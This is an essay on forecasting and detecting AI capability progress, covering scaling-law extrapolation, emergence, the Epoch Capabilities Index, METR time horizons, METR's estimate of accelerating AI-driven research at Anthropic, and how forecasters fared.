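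In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, the three critics of emergence and Noam Levi tested how far this kind of extrapolation reaches (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sets of mathematics problems. They hid the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicted them from models trained with less. On school-level problems, predictions for one attempt or 100 attempts were reliable only if the smaller training runs included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −log(pass rate) was then about 10%, which for a true pass rate of 5% means predicting between 3.7% and 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts, reliable predictions required a run with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

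They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution written in advance. The constants in this relationship hardly changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But its predictions were no more accurate overall, and a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that a model that doesn't exist yet would assign to the reference solution.

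Extrapolation works on some tasks and fails on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. Most of these patterns are not abrupt transitions, so a failed extrapolation is poor evidence that an ability has emerged.

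Lourie and colleagues also found that CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, where the researchers used different models and a different number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data seemed better. A forecaster therefore has to check that a trend holds in the exact setting of the forecast.

Forecasters can simplify the problem by predicting loss from compute and then ability from loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. The requirement for the same data is restrictive because developers usually change the data between model generations.

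### Comparing models from many developers

A developer's model family often has only three to five sizes, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore combines 77 models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so plotting all the models against compute would obscure the trend.

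Ruan and colleagues placed models on a scale built from their scores on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three weighted combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the differences in scores between models, and the most important combination alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within each model family, that combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

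They then related the combinations to harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values for the three combinations and the other letters are constants. Such a curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs quickly, although its formula never changes.

To test the method, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which are on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The predictions were accurate, with much smaller squared errors than predictions from compute alone. The weaker models had often scored only slightly above chance.

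Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 450 times as much compute to train as the most compute-intensive of the weaker models, and the formulas still worked. This is a much stronger test than fitting old data, but it is not a forecast made before training, because the formulas use a model's scores on the common tests. Predicting an untrained model's abilities requires first estimating those scores from compute. That is reasonable for a larger model in a known family, but risky for a new family whose efficiency is unknown.

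The same approach, applied to models that scored more than ten points lower than GPT-4, predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. Programming scores were especially informative. A forecaster could repeat such an analysis with only a few models. In a separate test on mathematics problems, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

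If every existing model still performs at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues address this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss, so a weaker model can show an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger one. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the ability appear in even weaker models.

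To make a forecast, they take versions of a small model saved at different points in its training, all of which still guess. They fine-tune each version on different amounts of data and find the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They describe this loss, E, by

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants. Finally, they extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

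Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. (A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower typically gives the correct token about 10% more probability.) When they used all the saved versions, their predictions succeeded on all four tests. They then left out the later saved versions to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

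| Test | How much more compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If training compute doubles every six months, as it did in the 2010s, these figures correspond to about six months to a year of warning. OpenAI's extrapolation reached much further, across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it predicted performance on tasks that OpenAI's small models could already sometimes do.

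The four tests also do not measure the false alarm rate, because larger models were already known to pass all of them. An error of 0.1 nats can be large. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. They calculated that this loss corresponds to a model with 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). By the same conversion, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 that large, so nobody can check the forecast.

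### Different random starts, different abilities

All these methods assume that training the same model twice would produce the same abilities. This is not always true, because training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and a group that had not, with few in between. The split remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so it was not an artefact of the metric.

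The chance of a model ending up in the successful group rose gradually with size. Suppose that failures score 10% and successes 90%, and that the share of successes rises from 30% at one size to 70% at a larger one. The average score rises from 34% to 66%, but the most common score jumps from 10% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump at almost any point. Even if the chance of success is 50% at both sizes, a quarter of such comparisons will show the smaller model failing and the larger one succeeding.

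There was also a real threshold, since models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers and the first successes appeared abruptly at a certain minimum size. But a majority of models succeeded only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasters should predict both the probability that a training run succeeds and how well a successful model performs.

Training a leading model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers approximated the experiment with Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced the weights in its top layers with random numbers and retrained it on news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around 25% or higher. Random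 guessing gives 25%, so the experiment mostly measured whether the models had learned to answer in multiple-choice format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in complete training runs. They examined ten Pythia runs with different seeds at each of five sizes. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters learned a simple repetition task, but some smaller models never did. The models that learned the task did so at widely varying times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

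To find out what changed when a model gained an ability, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first saved version with the ability into the last one without it. Copying the patterns of 16 components closed most of the performance gap, so these patterns were the bottleneck. But the patterns and the ability appeared between the same two saved versions, typically 1,000 training steps apart, so monitoring the patterns would not necessarily give any warning.

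Some components of an ability form before the ability itself. Howe, whose rule predicted when small models would learn to continue repeated sequences, also looked for the precursor to this ability in seven series of public models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The precursor came first in all three generations of models. In OLMo 2, for example, it was present after 1 billion tokens of training, while the ability was absent then and present at the next saved version, after 21 billion. Because no versions were saved in between, the real lead time could be much shorter. Each public series also has only one run per configuration, so these models cannot be used to test whether the precursor would predict differences between seeds.

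### Crashing waves or rising tides?

Tests such as MMLU are only loosely related to what people do at work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, examines whether AI takes over real work tasks abruptly. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. The researchers had GPT-5 write six concrete examples of each task, selected one or two, and gave each selected example to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

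People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers, without being told that AI had written them. They gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

The study defines abruptness by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = α + β log₁₀T,

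where T is the time a person needs and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p. If β is strongly negative, models succeed on nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fail on nearly all longer ones. As models improve, that boundary sweeps over longer tasks like a crashing wave, and workers see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. If β is close to zero, success rises on short and long tasks together, like a tide.

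Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope β at −0.27, and at −1.08 for METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. The two slopes imply the following success rates, starting from a task on which models succeed 60% of the time.

| Slope | Task ten times as long | Task 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (work tasks) | 53% | 47% |
| −1.08 (METR's tasks) | 34% | 15% |

The slope was also shallow within job families. It was between −0.14 and −0.39 in about half of the 22 families and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the others. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as the tide picture predicts, but larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

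Progress was still fast. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continues, most of the tasks will reach the following success rates by 2030.

| Standard | Success rate across all models tested | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least good enough to use | 60% | 88–97% |
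| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

Mertens and colleagues regard the projections as an upper bound, because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow. An AI system that speeds up its own development would instead make progress faster than the projections assume.

The task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This growth looks explosive because the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, so even a small improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates. The slope of the curve also greatly affects how sudden the change feels. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, success on a task of fixed length would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90% if the slope were −0.27, but only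 three years if it were −1.08.

The researchers tested several explanations for why their curve was flatter than METR's. METR's set includes tasks a few seconds long that models almost never fail, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changed its slope to −0.99. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap. Curves for individual models were also much flatter than METR's, so the result did not come from mixing strong and weak models.

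They think the type of task is a more likely reason. Finding a subtle bug requires a chain of correct steps, as in the ten-step example, whereas a memo or lesson plan can still be good with a few weak sentences. This is plausible, but the design of the study probably contributes too. Each task had to fit into about 150 words and each answer into 700, with all the necessary information supplied. Many jobs take days because someone has to gather information, work with files or deal with other people, and the study left out that work.

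Disagreement among raters may also have flattened the curve. If true success fell from 90% to 50% as tasks got longer, and raters misjudged one answer in five at random, measured success would fall only from 74% to 50%, and the estimated slope would be about half the real one. Mertens and colleagues excluded careless raters and think that imperfect ratings are unlikely to have biased their results much, but even careful experts can disagree about whether a manager would accept a memo.

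The results apply to text-based work that models might speed up by at least 10%, and to models released up to August 2025. They measure what models can do when given everything they need, not whether companies use them.

A flat curve also does not rule out sudden gains on individual tasks. Suppose models went from always failing to always succeeding on each task, but at times that varied between tasks and were unrelated to task length. The average success rate would still rise smoothly, and β would be zero. Researchers would have to test the same task on many generations of models to detect such jumps, but this study tested each example on only five models. Gradual average progress across thousands of tasks is therefore compatible with an abrupt transition for the people who do one of them.

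## Detecting an acceleration in current AI progress

Analysts may be able to recognise a change of pace soon after it begins, even if nobody forecast it. A single benchmark is of little use for this because it only separates models that score well above zero but well below perfect, and leading models often pass through that range within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of capability, and analysts can look for a break in the trend on that scale.

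### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 score 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 3.5 and 4 would both score above 99%, so their scores on this benchmark would barely differ.

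Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Suppose an old model scores 12% on the benchmark above and a newer one scores 50%. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 12% and a third model scores 50%. The third model is therefore one unit above the old one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared errors. They did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Doubling every C and D and halving every α, for instance, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The published index (ECI) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August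 2025, at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

### Fitting a break

To look for a break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T),

where y is the score, t is time and T is the date of the break. The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards, and the two lines meet at T. A computer tried 5,000 possible dates, found the best a, b and c for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error. Epoch AI then repeated the whole procedure on random resamples of the data to see how much the answers varied.

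| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so analysts use scores that penalise extra parameters. On one such score, the AIC, the bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, where lower is better. That gives odds of exp(5.2/2), or about 13 to 1, in favour of the break. The bent line also scored better in 90% of the resamples on the AIC, and in about 80% on the BIC, a stricter score. However, searching thousands of dates makes it easier to find a break by luck, and neither score fully allows for that. Epoch AI also compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with a smooth curve.

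### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested a similar procedure on simulated scores, for which they knew the right answer. In each simulation, benchmarks got harder at a steady pace while the capability of models suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. The procedure used only the scores. It flagged an acceleration if the slope after the best-fitting break exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

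With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations without any acceleration, the procedure raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the procedure caught every one, only 23% of its alarms would be correct, or 44% at the lowest false alarm rate. False alarms are probably so common because few record-setting models appear within a few months, so one or two lucky results can double the slope. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

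On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of their threshold of 2. They also extended the trend visible at the start of September 2024, and this forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a start date just before these models arrived, so this test is close to the worst case for a straight-line forecast.

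The miss was small at first because the new trend is only 0.08 units above the old one three months after such a break. By comparison, the ten best models in late 2025 were spread over about 0.2 units.

### Eight curves, four measures

Progress can also speed up gradually, without a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves: a straight line, a line with at most one break, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and five curves that bend upwards, including an exponential and a hyperbola. It fits them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming test.

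Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting, as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of technologies. It fitted each curve to only the early data (up to June 2024 for the ECI), measured the curve's error over the next six months, and repeated this with one more observation each time. Curves that overfit past data do badly on this test.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated since 2023. The two separate lines predicted best across these three, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth law. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from these data whether to expect steady progress at the new pace or further acceleration, let alone a finite-time singularity.

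The success of the separate lines does not mean that anyone could have forecast the break, because an analyst can draw a line for reasoning models only after several of them exist, and none was public before September 2024. The three measures are also not independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics tests as the mathematics index.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. This may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them to work under those limits. But the index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might also have missed a real acceleration.

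Epoch AI updated the ECI trend with data from September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had improved almost linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other one. The change was therefore both a jump in level and an increase in slope. The jump equaled about nine months of earlier progress, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required in its survey of technologies.

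This jump may explain why the 90% interval for the April 2024 break ends before the first reasoning model appeared. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. A method that forces its segments to meet has to place the bend before the jump, so the estimated date may be several months too early. Some of the change may also have started before September, since developers were altering several parts of training around the same time.

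Epoch AI's update also shows how long it might take to notice another doubling of the pace. It gives a range that should contain 90% of new records, and in late 2026 the top of that range is about six points above the line. If the pace rose from 14 to 28 points a year, a typical new record would reach the top of the range after about five months.

### METR's time horizon

Time horizons provide a second view of the 2024 break. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original study found that the doubling time may have dropped from seven months to four in 2024, which is a 1.75-fold acceleration. Epoch AI's break-fitting method put the acceleration at only 40%, and dated it to October 2024. The two scales agree well in general. On Ho and colleagues' scale,

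time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

so steady growth in C means exponential growth in the time horizon. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 180 minutes, while METR measured 137.

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially and that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Continued exponential growth is not in itself evidence of another break, and the new tasks would make a modest change in the doubling time hard to interpret.

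Long horizons take a lot of work to measure because METR compares models with skilled people doing the same tasks. If two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, the comparison takes 3,200 hours. Many of the human times are therefore rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

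The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

Some of the new tasks require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend break on checkable tasks therefore may not extend to tasks that require judgement.

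### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether development at Anthropic had accelerated. They studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

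The assessment relies on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The 95% interval does not account for uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Under other reasonable analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would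 not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without that contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But METR thought that other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

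Outsiders cannot check the attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are no reason to reject the conclusion, but they mean the public has to treat the 80% figure as expert opinion rather than a measurement.

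### Jump, new slope or late arrival?

Some of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time jump in capability. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger model family than Anthropic's earlier models. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line through those models, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored only about one point above the line. This looks more like the effect of a larger model than of faster research.

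In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that a single jump at Mythos could fit the data from public models alone, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

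The choice of scale mattered too. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Mythos seemed to be on trend on a chart of ECI scores, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in only 2.2 months. A reader pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, so converting between the scales was apparently enough to change the answer.

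The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI reflected an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company thus had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have come later simply because its reasoning training did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak.

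This is a serious alternative, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration. If Anthropic is going through a delayed version of OpenAI's change, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the change instead, the pace should keep rising as models improve, unless some other bottleneck slows research. A year of data on either side of October 2025 is too little to tell which explanation is right.

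The best score across all companies can also start rising faster when no company's own progress has sped up. Suppose that one company's best model scores 150 and improves by 10 points a year, while another's scores 145 and improves by 20. After six months both score 155, and the second company takes the lead. The best score then rises twice as fast as before, although neither company has changed its pace. An analyst could have forecast this acceleration six months ahead by tracking each company separately, but not by tracking only the best score.

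A similar effect can make a total's growth rate rise smoothly. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

### Does capability have a unit?

A more basic objection applies to every result above. To show that progress has accelerated, analysts need a scale on which each point means the same improvement, as each degree means the same increase in temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but they can't measure how much better one is than another. For example, an AI system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts is vastly more valuable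 than one that never does, while a rise from 98% to 99% would matter much less.

Lewis is right that smooth acceleration depends on the scale. If capability C rises by one unit a year, then C² accelerates and log C slows down, and all three put the models in the same order. But a sharp break does not depend on the scale in this way. Let f(C) be any smooth rescaling that always rises with C. Its rate of change is

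df/dt = f′(C) · dC/dt.

The factor f′(C) is the same just before and just after the break, so it cancels in the ratio of the two rates. If C is 130 and its growth doubles from 8 to 16 points a year, the growth rate of C² also doubles, from 2,080 to 4,160 a year.

Real data are too sparse for analysts to make full use of this. They compare average slopes over a year or more on each side of the change, and the choice of scale can affect the ratio over that much time. This also requires the 2024 change to be sharp, and Epoch AI could not rule out a smooth curve. The objection about scale therefore weakens the estimates of 1.85 or 1.9 more than it weakens the claim that something changed when reasoning models arrived.

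### Benchmarks and real work

Developers train their models hardest on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. Part of any acceleration may therefore come from training that increasingly resembles the tests. Ho and colleagues found signs that different companies' models specialise in different tasks. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, but worse on one that involves images.

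Epoch AI accepts that its result may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, and METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. A narrow acceleration can still be real and important, because programming is a large part of AI research and faster progress there could speed up the development of later models, even if their other abilities did not improve. But an analyst who finds an acceleration only in programming should forecast one in programming rather than in AI as a whole.

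*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results more directly with real work. It converts ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and checks them against data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. For the same models, the ECI scores suggest horizons of more than six hours, while the internal data give about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

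Several things could widen this gap even if the benchmarks are accurate, including the choice of an 80% success threshold. Suppose models have the same 50% horizon on benchmarks and internal work, but success falls off half as steeply with task length in internal work. If the log-odds of success on the benchmarks fall by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, as Mertens and colleagues estimated for METR's tasks, the 80% horizon on the benchmarks is 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon. In internal work, with half that slope, it is about 370 times shorter. The 80% horizons would therefore differ 19-fold.

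Another possible reason, which Naam discusses, is that some internal tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them with the information given, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam's comparison also depends on the conversion from ECI to time horizon, which adds its own error.

Changes in the gap matter more for detecting an acceleration than its size, because a constant factor of 33 would not affect the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. A shallow success curve cannot explain this, because shallow curves make horizons grow faster, as in Mertens and colleagues' study. The slow growth therefore suggests that success rates hardly rose.

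Two noisy estimates over a period as short as four months can easily give the wrong growth rate. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. The comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google, but it does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. Regular internal data from all the leading developers, including success rates on tasks of fixed length, would settle much of this dispute.

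### How late was the recognition?

The lead time was negative for both breaks. For the 2024 acceleration, the table gives lead times measured from April 2024, Epoch AI's best estimate of the break date, and from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

| Change | Public finding | Months after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 acceleration | METR's original study, March 2025: a possible acceleration | 6 to 11 |
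| 2024 acceleration | Ho and colleagues, November 2025: a 1.95-fold acceleration | 14 to 19 |
| 2024 acceleration | Epoch AI, April 2026: acceleration on three of four measures | 19 to 24 |
| Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025 | METR, November 2026: about twice the earlier pace | 13 |

In the simulations, a doubling took only two to three months to detect. But an analyst who wants few false alarms has to wait for more models, compare several measures and rule out a simple jump. Someone also has to think of doing the analysis and publish it. The first sign of the 2024 break came fairly soon, and most of the delay after that came from establishing that the break was real.

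People inside Anthropic had stronger signs of an acceleration before the public did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August 2026 described AI as speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

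Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed it. METR published that finding 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If METR's central estimate of the pace is correct, Anthropic made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about seven months.

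## How forecasters have done

The acceleration at Anthropic also tested forecasters, because one group had published probabilities for it beforehand. The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research and regularly publishes the resulting dates. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates had hardly changed and that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

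### The speed-up that the AI Futures Project missed

The August forecasts relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The group subtracted 1 from uplift to get the gain, estimated how long the gain takes to double, and extended the curve until AI reached the level of an "Automated Coder". At that level, a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the gain doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. The group had previously used METR's time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

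In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what METR's estimates implied for their model and concluded that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least that much by November 2026.

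A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a doubling as the example. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both more compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

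√(labour × compute for experiments),

so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

An event with a probability of 4% should happen one time in 25, so a single miss does not prove the model wrong. The outcome is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.24. To raise someone's probability from 4% to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up of that size as without one. Lifland and colleagues evidently thought the evidence was about that strong.

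The error in timing is harder to excuse, because METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, ten months before the August forecast, so the forecasters missed a change already under way. Outsiders had little evidence except what Anthropic's staff reported about their own productivity. In spring 2026 the staff said a new model made them about four times as productive, but, as Todd recounts, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the real figure at about 1.6. The AI Futures Project had a similar estimate. A gain of that size would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, which left roughly two years until takeoff in the group's default model. There was good reason to discount the staff's figure, because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. But if METR's later estimate is right, the discount was probably too large, or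 became outdated within months.

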